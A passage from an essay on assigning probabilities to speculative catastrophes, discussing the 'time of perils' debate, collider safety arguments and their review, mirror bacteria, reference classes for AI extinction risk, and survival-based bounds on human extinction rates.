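Multiplying conditions can also mislead. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* quotes a creationist who reasoned that a cell needs 60,000 proteins assembled in particular combinations, put the odds against this happening by chance at 10⁴⁴⁷⁸²⁹⁶ to one, and concluded that these were the odds in favour of God. Alexander calls this "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been". The multiplication may well have been correct, but it gave the probability that a cell would come together at random in one step, which isn't how biologists think life arose. The creationist hadn't allowed for the chance that he was calculating the wrong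 thing.

A sceptic who dismisses a catastrophe by listing twenty conditions and multiplying their probabilities can make the same mistake. The conditions may tend to come true together, or the catastrophe could happen without them.

### Perils and carols

In December 2025, three people argued about how to assign a probability to a claim when there are no equally likely outcomes to count. The claim in dispute was the time of perils, the idea that risk is high now and will be low later. It is the kind of speculative claim about the future for which somebody has to choose a p, though it isn't itself a catastrophe claim.

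Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that believing in a high risk of extinction does little to show that reducing the risk is overwhelmingly important, because a species that survives this century may well be wiped out in a later one. The exception is if risk is high now but will soon fall sharply, the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he thought was probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replied that a critic has to show the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just probably false, because even a 1% chance that it is true gives surviving the present enormous expected value. Chappell based this partly on Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments.

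In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad answered that the probability might well be vanishingly small. The version of the hypothesis that produces the biggest numbers makes several strong claims at once:

- the risk of extinction or similar disaster is startlingly high at present, for example 10–20% this century
- it will fall dramatically within a few centuries
- the fall will be by four or five orders of magnitude
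- the risk will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years

He didn't think it obvious that all of this together deserved a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. His rule was that strong claims about the long-term future start with trivial probabilities and stay there until somebody gives a good argument for them.

Chappell objected to the rule because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He said Thorstad was "stacking the deck" by treating his own starting point as the default, so that anyone with a different one had to do all the arguing. Anyone who wants to change someone's mind has to give them an argument, whether they put the probability at 10⁻¹⁵ or 1%. Chappell also found some of Thorstad's assumptions very implausible. In an earlier post, *x risk agnosticism*, he had complained that Thorstad seemed to rule out settling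 other stars within the next two thousand years.

The same post gives two ways the time of perils might come about. Humanity might spread so widely among the stars that no disaster could reach everyone, or safe and very capable AI might do more to help people prevent disasters than cause them. Chappell doesn't claim that either is likely, but either could bring about several items on Thorstad's list together. If humanity spreads across the galaxy, the fall in risk, the size of the fall and its permanence might all follow. Anyone who gave each item a small probability and multiplied them would get far too low an answer.

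David Mathers, commenting under *Epistemics (Part 10)*, wasn't sure that Thorstad was wrong about the number. He did think that the time of carols was a bad comparison, and he had several reasons:

- The carols are far more specific. It is like comparing a prediction that there will be cars on Mars in 2120 with a prediction that there will be a humanoid crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol.
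- People have actually argued that the risk of extinction is high at present, which is half of the time of perils. Nobody argues for the carols.
- People generally don't want everyone to die, and will probably go on not wanting it for a very long time. So they may try to bring about a future with low risk, whereas there's little reason to expect a lasting demand for compulsory carols. He thought this the most important difference.
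- The carols strike everyone as silly straight away, and the time of perils doesn't. Mathers would give some weight to that reaction, though he wondered whether it was really separate from the point about specificity.

The remark about motives is the best of these, as Mathers thought. A goal that many people share is a kind of mechanism that makes some futures much more likely than their share of the list of possible futures would suggest, as the polls did for Clinton. A shared goal isn't enough on its own, since people have wanted many things for thousands of years without getting them. The point about silliness is weaker, because adding details can make a sober claim sound silly, and those details lower its probability however the claim sounds.

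The Clinton example suggests that Chappell is right about the burden of proof. A rule that strong claims start near zero is safe when the claims are like lottery tickets, but not when some have a known way of coming true and others don't, and deciding which is which already takes an argument. But this doesn't justify assigning a probability of 1%. Chappell says that his numbers illustrated how expected value works for readers who shared his starting point, and that he wasn't trying to persuade people who think the probability is negligible.

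Asking what well-informed people find plausible did not help either. Thorstad reported that nearly all of his academic readers had even less confidence than he did in many of the claims he criticises, and that journals mostly rejected his papers because referees or editors thought the claims too poor to be worth refuting. Mathers doubted that this was typical. He guessed that most philosophers would say they had no idea how plausible the time of perils was, except that it was quite unlikely, which could mean 1% or one in a billion.

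One commenter under *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* tried to turn the charge of overconfidence around. Suppose Alice gives the time of perils a 10% chance and Bob gives it 10⁻²⁰. Bob looks wildly overconfident. But if both are asked how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century, assuming it lasts that long, Bob can say one in 1,000. Alice seems to need an absurdly tiny number, because otherwise humanity won't last long enough for the future to be so valuable.

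The commenter later withdrew this. Alice can say that the risk falls in proportion to the number of centuries survived, so that it is about one in 50 in the 50th century and one in 1,000 in the thousandth. Nobody would call that arrogant, and it still makes the expected length of the future infinite. (It isn't really Thorstad's version of the time of perils, though. A risk that declines like this takes thousands of centuries to fall as far as his list requires it to fall in a few.)

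These disagreements carry over to the floor in full. If one person gives a catastrophe a prior probability of 1% and another gives it 10⁻¹⁵, and both think the safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, their floors are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁸. The floors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, just as the priors were.

### What if the judgement of implausibility is wrong?

Someone who gives a claim a prior probability of 10⁻¹² presumably has an argument for that number, such as a list of unlikely conditions, and that argument might be flawed too.

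Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the 10⁻¹² is badly wrong, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then the earlier probability must be at least 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵, rather than 10⁻¹². If the safety argument has a flaw rate of one in a thousand, the floor rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, ten million times higher. A critic could then doubt the one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, then whatever supports the next figure, and so on without end.

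David Hume worried about a regress like this in the eighteenth century. Any judgement might be mistaken, and so might the judgement of how likely the mistake is, and he feared that these doubts would add up until no belief was left. *Fading Foundations* (2017), a book about infinite regresses of reasons, starts from the idea that good reasons are usually only probable, and defends a solution on that basis. Probabilities make this regress less frightening than it looks. If each layer of reasoning has a 1% chance of failing when the layers before it have failed, then the chance that the first layer fails is 1%, that the first two both fail is one in 10,000, and that the first three all fail is one in a million. Deeper layers matter only if the first three all fail, so they can't change the answer by more than one in a million.

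One in a million is low enough for most purposes, but it is a billion times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. Someone defending the lower figure needs either many more layers or a reason to think that the catastrophe remains very improbable even when the earlier layers fail.

Bob's lottery ticket stays improbable in that way. You can be wrong about the draw, and about why you were wrong, and his chance of winning is still about one in a billion. The same is true of a claim that the world will end in one particular second. At most one such claim can be true, so no number of doubts can make all of them much more probable.

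The low probability of the time of carols is only partly of this kind. If the captors choose their entertainment on a whim, there are endless alternatives to carols, and a mistake about human nature is unlikely to make carols in particular more probable. But estimating the chance that somebody will one day gain power over all of humanity is an ordinary political judgement, and people make mistakes in those.

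So a claim can safely have a tiny prior probability if it is one of many similar claims. But if the prior is tiny only because of an argument, a critic can apply the floor to that argument too.

### Does the pencil come back?

Ord and colleagues faced something like this regress when they applied their method to their own paper. Even if the method had only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate stayed near 10⁻⁷, compared with the report's 10⁻⁹.

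Someone who believes that dropping a pencil could destroy the world can, it seems, make the same argument. We can grant that the chance is probably no more than 10⁻¹⁵. The believer will say there is surely a 10% chance that this estimate is overconfident and that one in a million is right. The probability would then be about 10⁻⁷, and each dropped pencil would kill 650 people in expectation.

The arithmetic is correct, and calling 10% a small chance doesn't refute it, because the highest probabilities dominate an average over several possible ones. Keeping the pencil's probability below 10⁻¹² requires giving the one-in-a-million figure a chance of less than one in a million.

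The believer's mistake is to ask for a 10% chance that one particular number is right for pencils, with no evidence for that number. Ord and colleagues say that their method could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed, and that this would be very big news. But they were asking how far to trust a way of treating safety reports, which they had spent a paper defending. That method can be sound even when the numbers fed into it are nonsense.

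All the pencils dropped so far are evidence against it. If the one in a million theory were true, ten million drops would have had only about a one in 22,000 chance of all passing safely, so someone who initially gave the theory a 10% probability should now give it about one in 200,000. That lowers the risk per pencil from 10⁻⁷ to about 5 × 10⁻¹². But the believer can propose a smaller risk that ten million drops wouldn't have revealed, such as one in a billion, so the record alone doesn't settle the question.

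A stronger reason to doubt the claim is that pencils aren't special. If some unknown law of physics made a falling pencil dangerous, we would expect it to make acorns, hailstones and dropped spoons dangerous too, and vastly more of those have fallen harmlessly. The claim therefore needs a law that singles out pencils and spares everything else that has ever fallen. We could just as well invent a law about spoons, or about any of a huge number of other things, and finding a mistake in our physics wouldn't make the pencil law any likelier than the others.

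Cosmic rays play the same role in the collider case as the hailstones, but with a physical difference that might matter: anything cosmic rays produced would be moving too fast to stay on Earth. Before Giddings and Mangano dealt with that worry, someone who gave it a 10% chance of being important could at least have named the possible flaw behind that number.

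## How much scrutiny has the safety argument survived?

Physicists have spent years looking for mistakes in the argument that colliders are safe, but nobody has done the same for the argument that pencils are safe. People who deny premise 1 of the objection, that every safety argument has at least some fixed chance of being flawed, think this difference matters. An argument that has survived years of attack by able critics is less likely to be flawed than a new one.

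A safety argument is surely less likely to be wrong if it has survived more scrutiny. But critics examine serious claims rather than silly ones, so the safety arguments against the silliest doomsday stories may be the least tested.

### Calculation, model and theory

How much a check helps depends on the kind of mistake in the argument. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculation, and give historical examples of errors in each.

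Calculation errors are the easiest to catch, since someone else can redo the calculation, but people still miss some of them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Programmers used a standard Java search routine for nine years before anyone found a bug in it, because the bug appeared only with very long lists. Bugs that appear only in extreme cases are a worry for anyone calculating the chances of extreme events.

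Rechecking a calculation won't reveal that the model behind it is wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the nuclear theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. A colleague who checked their arithmetic with the same list of reactions would have got the same wrong answer, because finding the mistake required asking what was missing from the list.

Theory errors are worse still. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through it that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't allow for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about, so no reviewer could have caught the error.

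Scrutiny removes calculation errors quickly, model errors more slowly, and some theory errors only when the science advances. The type of error also affects the fallback probability. If a safety argument fails because of an arithmetic slip, the catastrophe is probably still about as unlikely as everyone thought. If the physics is wrong, the probability is much harder to estimate. An argument that has survived a lot of checking is less likely to be flawed, but any remaining flaw is more likely to be in the physics.

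### How often are scientists wrong?

To get a rough starting figure for the flaw rate, Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was 6.3 in 100,000. The researchers who calculated that rate also estimated that it would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. On those figures, journals retract only between one in 16 and one in 160 of the papers they would retract with that much scrutiny, so a paper may have escaped retraction only because nobody has checked it closely.

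These numbers come from medicine and biology, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may do better. They also point out that a paper can be badly flawed without being retracted, so retractions give a lower bound on serious flaws. But some retractions are for misconduct, and a retracted paper can still have a true conclusion. More recent counts don't help much. Nature reported a record of more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, but that count is better evidence about fraud than about honest mistakes. Most of the papers came from a single publisher, Hindawi, which was withdrawing them after finding that people had manipulated its peer review.

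To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues used studies of hospital drug charts. These found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%, and 15–40% of the errors were in the dose. The dosing error rate was therefore about 1–2%, even among people who know that a mistake could kill someone. Physicists have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better, and thought one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess. They also cited a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying, though few rounding errors would overturn a conclusion.

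There are no reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, but even small chances of error at each step add up over a long argument. One of the safety papers for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York in 2000, needed about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of a disaster was below two in a billion. If the chance of a mistake at each step is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%. With the one in 1,000 chance suggested by hospital figures, it is 3%.

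Some mistakes don't matter. Careful authors leave a margin, and an error of a factor of two won't use up a margin of a thousand. The 3% is the chance of any mistake, so the chance of one that ruins the argument must be lower.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose that 1% of a certain kind of safety argument are flawed, and that a good reviewer catches nine flaws out of ten. Out of 10,000 arguments, 100 are flawed. The reviewer rejects 90 of those and passes the other 10, along with the 9,900 sound ones. An argument that has passed the review therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being flawed, a tenth of what it was. In general, if the flaw rate starts at f and the reviewer catches a share d of the flaws, then the flaw rate after a clean review is

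f·(1 − d) / (1 − f·d)

If d is zero, the flaw rate stays at f, no matter how long the review took or how distinguished the reviewer was. Under this formula, attention lowers the flaw rate only if it can uncover mistakes. The fear that RHIC would make strangelets attracted plenty of attention in 1999. But in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson says that media interest died down once physicists had issued reassuring reports, and didn't return when another physicist found serious errors in them.

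A second reviewer who is just as good reduces the flaw rate to about 0.01% if the two reviewers don't tend to miss the same flaws, but that condition is hard to meet.

### Three layers at the Large Hadron Collider

Adding arguments can also lower the flaw rate. If a safety case contains several arguments, each sufficient on its own, it fails only if all of them fail. Ord and colleagues praise the main safety paper for the Large Hadron Collider for taking this approach.

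That paper, by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asks whether a tiny black hole made in the collider could eat the Earth. Its arguments come in an order, and each matters only if the ones before it are wrong:

- The black hole would decay almost at once. In quantum physics anything that can decay does, unless a conservation law protects it, and no such law would protect this black hole. It should last something like 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
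- If it somehow didn't decay, it would probably have an electric charge, because the particles that made it did. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes like it for billions of years, and these would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which are still here. To be dangerous, the black hole would have to lose its charge without decaying, and Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory that allows this.
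- If it were stable and uncharged after all, the danger would depend on extra dimensions of space, which the theory needs for such black holes to form in the first place. If those dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to eat the Earth than the solar system has left. If they affect it at larger distances, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarf stars, and astronomers can see white dwarfs over a billion years old.

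For the last argument, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star, so that any error would probably overstate the danger.

If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of failing *when the earlier ones have failed*, then all three fail one time in a million. The condition in italics matters because whatever made the first argument fail might also affect the second.

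The first two arguments are related, because a black hole would lose its charge by a process that follows quantum principles much like those behind its decay. Such overlap would normally weaken the safety case, but here it helps, because a black hole is dangerous only if it loses its charge and does not decay. If physicists have misunderstood quantum theory so badly that black holes neither decay nor lose their charge, the survival of the Earth and the Sun is again good evidence of safety.

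The second and third arguments both assume that cosmic rays would make these black holes often enough. If that were badly wrong, the Earth, the Sun and the white dwarfs would all be weaker evidence. Giddings and Mangano tried to guard against this by assuming the least favourable mixture of particles in cosmic rays, even though the evidence at the time was against it.

### Mistakes in common

A shared mistake limits how much extra arguments can help. Suppose two arguments each have a 1% chance of containing a mistake of their own. If nothing connects them, both fail one time in 10,000. Now add a one in 1,000 chance that both depend on the same false assumption. The chance that both fail becomes

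0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about one in 900. A third argument of the same kind only reduces this to about one in 999, and no number of further ones can get it below one in 1,000. After the first two arguments, it's more useful to look for the false assumption than to write a third.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, warned that the arguments for RHIC's safety were not fully independent. RHIC's defenders had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets didn't exist, and they also had evidence from space, where similar collisions happen naturally. But physicists needed theory to interpret that evidence, so if the theory was wrong, the evidence might be weaker too.

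Two groups of physicists in the same episode, one reporting to Brookhaven and one at CERN, also shared a simpler mistake. Both had worked out upper limits on the risk, the Brookhaven group from the survival of the Moon and the CERN group from how often stars explode. The CERN group put the risk over RHIC's ten-year life below two in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs. At two in 100 million each, the expected number of times the Earth is destroyed is one, which means a 63% chance that it happens at least once. The Brookhaven group described a limit of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

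Kent later guessed that the Brookhaven group, having shown that a *high* probability of disaster was wildly inconsistent with the Moon's survival, may have assumed that this ruled out small probabilities too. The CERN group used different evidence but made much the same mistake. Its employer also had different interests. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Johnson points out that CERN could have gained from a delay at RHIC, so the CERN group had no obvious motive to understate the risk.

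Johnson also describes a failure in the Large Hadron Collider's own engineering. One of its magnet units blew up during a test in 2007, because the designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a very simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had overlooked it as well. If each review had an independent 90% chance of noticing, the chance that all four would miss it was one in 10,000. It seems likelier that the reviewers all took the same thing for granted. (Explosions do draw attention to the one design where every check failed, so the example is somewhat unfair to engineers.)

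### Corrections, and corrections to the corrections

Kent (2000) had begun criticising the RHIC papers three years earlier in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, playing devil's advocate by looking for ways in which the evidence from space could be misleading. RHIC collides gold nuclei, but the most useful limits from the Moon relied on iron being a good enough substitute. If only collisions between very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival is not useful evidence. The argument from exploding stars relied on strangelets made in space lasting until they became part of a new star. But a strangelet that lasted for only a year, say, could still destroy the Earth from inside a laboratory while leaving no trace in the stars.

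In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a more general problem. The Earth's long survival is poor evidence that disasters are rare, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Ord and colleagues count this as a flaw in an important safety argument, and note that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed it.

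Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using the date of the Earth's formation. They reasoned that if disasters often sterilised parts of the universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, they calculated that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

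Kent then found a mistake in the repair. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent argued that a planet can't be hit by an asteroid or swallowed by a black hole before it exists. A planet that forms late therefore has the same chance of reaching any given age as one that forms early, so Earth's formation date is no evidence of how large the risk is. Kent also thought that the last step, which infers the risk from accelerators from the risk of natural disasters, could be off by a factor of a hundred.

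The first of these criticisms looks right for most disasters. It is weaker for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which could wipe out a region before any planet had formed there. Tegmark and Bostrom needed the formation date most for vacuum decay, because for black holes and strangelets they could also point to other planets and very old stars that still exist.

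Kent's 2003 paper also contained an error, which came to light after Eric Johnson queried it. In 2015 Kent added a note admitting that the paper had doubled one of the Brookhaven group's figures. The error did not affect the argument.

Given this record, it would be hard to claim that only one in 1,000 collider safety papers contains a mistake. Yet none of these discoveries was evidence that RHIC was dangerous. Kent's early criticisms did not challenge the theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC couldn't make dangerous strangelets, and the Brookhaven group regarded those reasons as sufficient by themselves. The flaw rate in the floor formula is the chance that the *whole* safety case is unsound. For a case with several layers, this can be far lower than the chance of finding an error somewhere in it.

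### Reviewers who all know each other

It matters, then, whether reviewers of a safety case are likely to share its authors' mistakes. Johnson thinks collider physicists are likely to share them. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson suspects the other half are their friends and acquaintances.

A five-person group reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider for CERN. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), confirmed and extended the reassuring conclusions that another CERN group had reached in 2003. Johnson says all five belonged to CERN's theory division, although the report lists one under a different affiliation. One of the five was Mangano, whose paper with Giddings was the foundation of the report. Ellis later told a magazine that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion".

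Johnson takes that remark as a sign of bias and connects it with the way the safety case kept changing while its conclusion stayed the same. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. In its 2003 report, CERN answered that black holes would evaporate. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned the work that led to the white dwarf argument.

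The physicists may have decided the answer in advance, or they may have had one very good reason and kept having to answer objections to the others. Ellis had said that the question always came back to cosmic rays. The history alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does make the physicists' agreement weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

Outside reviewers would help, but they usually know less. Suppose an argument has a 1% chance of an ordinary flaw and a 0.1% chance of one that everyone in the field would miss. An insider catches 90% of ordinary flaws and none of the others. An outsider catches 30% of each kind. After two insiders have reviewed the argument, the flaw rate is about 0.11%. A third insider would reduce it to about 0.10%, and an outsider would reduce it to about 0.08%. With these invented numbers, the first two reviewers should be insiders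 and the third should be an outsider.

Kent proposed having one team make the case for safety and another attack it, as people do for some other large hazards. Ord and colleagues suggest the same, with several rounds of criticism. This work may be unpleasant. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls that colleagues strongly resisted even the elementary point that the stakes matter as well as the probability. The leader of the CERN group had called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

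New work also counts as scrutiny when researchers redo the analysis from the beginning. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful. They used an improved method to calculate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and considered astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had included before.

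### Looking for the danger

Experts can test the danger claim, meaning the reasons to think a catastrophe will happen, as well as the safety argument. Testing the safety argument changes the floor's flaw rate, while testing the danger claim mainly changes its fallback probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Physicists who study whether strange matter could be stable are testing the danger claim.

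The second kind of scrutiny can produce alarming results. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting risks of mirror life", along with a long technical report. They concluded that mirror bacteria could do severe and widespread harm, and that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe. The threat sounds like science fiction, and someone who judged doomsday stories by how they sound might have dismissed it. Scientists have since argued about how far limits on related research should go.

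Nobody had made a mirror cell, and the warning could be mistaken, but it still deserves more weight than a frightening story from a stranger. The group said they had started out sceptical, and some researchers in the field had wanted to make mirror cells themselves, so they had reasons to hope for a different answer. The collider physicists, by contrast, reached the conclusion that let them run their machines. That doesn't make the physicists wrong, but a conclusion is better evidence when it goes against the interests of the people who reached it.

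Scrutiny lowers the floor if experts look hard for a way the catastrophe could happen and can't find one. If they find one, the old reassurance was unsound and the floor rightly goes up.

### The claim nobody has bothered to refute

Suppose someone claims that the world will end if anybody ever stacks 41 blue teacups in a bathtub. No physicist has published a refutation, no second team has looked for flaws in one, and none ever will. If scrutiny is what lowers the flaw rate, the argument against this claim seems to keep a high flaw rate because the claim is too ridiculous for anyone to study.

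Lack of scrutiny raises the floor, but never above p, the claim's probability before the safety argument. The floor reaches p when the argument is worthless, which means a flaw rate of 1. For the teacups, p might be 10⁻¹⁵. A claim that started at one in 1,000 and faces a well-checked safety argument with a flaw rate of one in 10,000 has a floor of 10⁻⁷, a hundred million times that of the teacups. The teacup story's floor is low because the story was so implausible to begin with, so no refutation is needed.

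This reply is only as good as its estimate of p, and scientists' neglect of an idea is weaker evidence about p than one might think. Kent observed that in everyday research, scientists often ignore a hypothesis that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and rarely take seriously a scenario that needs two or three such hypotheses. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it means that scientists who ignore an idea may only be judging its probability to be below one in 100, or one in a million, rather than below 10⁻¹⁵. The rest of the teacups' improbability comes from the arbitrary number, the colour and the bathtub.

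Neglect matters much more when a claim has no such arbitrary details and nobody has investigated how it might come true, although somebody could. Then p may not be tiny, and the flaw rate may be close to 1. The danger from mirror bacteria was like this before people studied it properly. A few experts working on such a claim for a few months could change the floor by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

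But the community that would do the reviewing usually also decides which claims deserve the few months. If its members mistakenly agree that a claim is implausible, the claim never gets a review that might reveal the mistake. A biologist who shared her colleagues' enthusiasm for mirror cells would have had little reason to ask for a study of their dangers.

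## Which past cases should set the numbers?

Calculating the floor for a real claim requires a flaw rate and a fallback probability, and the obvious way to estimate them is to count what happened in similar cases. Ord and colleagues did this when they based a flaw rate for physics partly on retracted medical papers and hospital dosing errors. But they had to decide which cases were similar, and someone who decides differently will get a different floor.

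### One driver, many crash rates

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular driver will crash this year. It could use the crash rate for drivers in her city, drivers her age or drivers of the same make of car, and these rates differ. Each group is a possible reference class, and the difficulty of choosing between them is the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that almost everyone has this problem, not only people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the driver should guide the belief. Hájek thinks the theories of probability that avoid the problem do so by giving hardly any advice about what to believe.

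Hájek himself suggests that probabilities are always conditional. The driver has one chance of crashing given that she lives in this city and another given that she is 22. These don't conflict, and she has no unconditional chance of crashing. But the insurer still has to set a price, and Hájek concedes that his suggestion doesn't settle which of the chances to use.

Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they cover many drivers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The choice of past cases also matters less for car insurance. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that using a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.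 The same essay argues that no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to give a usable number.

### Where to file an AI catastrophe

People who aren't worried about AI often group fears about it with failed doomsday prophecies. Earlier generations worried about overpopulation, global cooling and coffee, and none of these ended the world.

Alexander looked at the sceptics' record instead. Someone who says that nobody will build human-level AI this century is claiming that a technology is out of reach, and experts who make such claims have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine", and Alexander says that Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it less than a day later. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903.

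These stories are evidence about the flaw rate of one safety argument, that AI is too hard to build. They don't help with the fallback probability, since a machine that experts called impossible may turn out to be harmless. They are also a collection of famous mistakes, which leaves out experts who were right, such as those who said that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes more systematically. For each class, he made several estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years, then averaged them in two ways. One of these, the geometric mean, is less sensitive to a single high estimate.

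| Reference class | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a far more capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems built so far | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The highest weighted average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Estimates also vary widely within classes. For species that meet a more capable one, they run from zero to 67%, because humans have been much worse for large animals than for most others. Using that class requires deciding whether people facing a superhuman AI would be more like large animals such as mammoths or more like species such as rats.

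Freitas-Groff gives reasons for and against each class. The class of known risks may give too low a figure, because an AI with goals might do more damage than an asteroid. It may also give too high a figure, because the danger from AI is more speculative.

### What 200 failed prophecies can show

Suppose people have made 200 prophecies of the end of the world, and all of them failed. How likely is the next one to come true?

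A standard answer is the rule of succession, which is due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. You start by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then adjust for the record. After n attempts with s successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if 200 prophecies have all failed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/202, or about 0.5%. Lowering that estimate to one in a billion would require about a billion failed prophecies.

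The result depends on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff's, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, would roughly halve the answer, to 0.25%. He admits that his extinction estimates for past inventions depend heavily on this choice, because no invention has ever caused human extinction.

If one prophecy in 20 came true, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be about one in 29,000, so prophets of doom are almost certainly less reliable than that. But if one in 1,000 came true, there would still be an 82% chance of 200 failures, and if one in a billion did, 200 failures would be practically certain. The record therefore favours one in a billion over one in 1,000 by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who gives the next prophecy a one in a billion chance may be right, but needs a reason other than this record.

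The rule also doesn't require anyone to accept 0.5%. It gives a prophecy with no record a probability of one half, which is an absurdly high starting point for the end of the world. And requiring at least 0.5% for every new prophecy would set a uniform floor, which is incoherent.

The record is also subject to the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out for the Earth's survival. Every list of extinction prophecies that anyone reads will contain only failures. Prophecies of smaller disasters don't have this problem, because survivors can record the successes. People who warned of a pandemic before 2020, for example, were right. But adding smaller disasters to the list means counting something other than extinction.

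### Two hundred thousand years of survival

It is possible to measure how much a selection effect like this matters. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, counted years of survival rather than failed prophecies. If humanity has a constant extinction rate of μ per year, its chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction had been one in 14,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it had been one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten, so the rate is probably lower than that too. If we count from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second figure becomes one in 870,000. This calculation doesn't require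 a list of natural dangers, so the limit also covers those that nobody has thought of.

To allow for the selection effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that humans had to take some further step, such as developing language, before they could do science. If extinction rates were high, the few species that took this step before dying out would mostly have taken it early, so their scientists would look back on a shorter history than ours. In the simplest model, where the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the selection effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

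It could matter much more if science always took a nearly fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have a long history, no matter how dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. Some people in Africa were already making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could probably have gone faster elsewhere too. They add that if extinctions came every 10,000 years on average, surviving for 200,000 would be a one in 200 million event, and that it would be very overconfident to give faster development even lower odds. (Their formula actually gives about one in 500 million, which doesn't affect the argument.)

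This also restores some of the failed prophecies' value as evidence. People could start a list when the first prophecy failed, without first having to survive another 199.

But the limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years. With the same one in ten standard, the formula gives a limit of about one in 35 on their yearly extinction risk, which is too high to be reassuring. A technology that nobody has built yet has no survival record to put into the formula.

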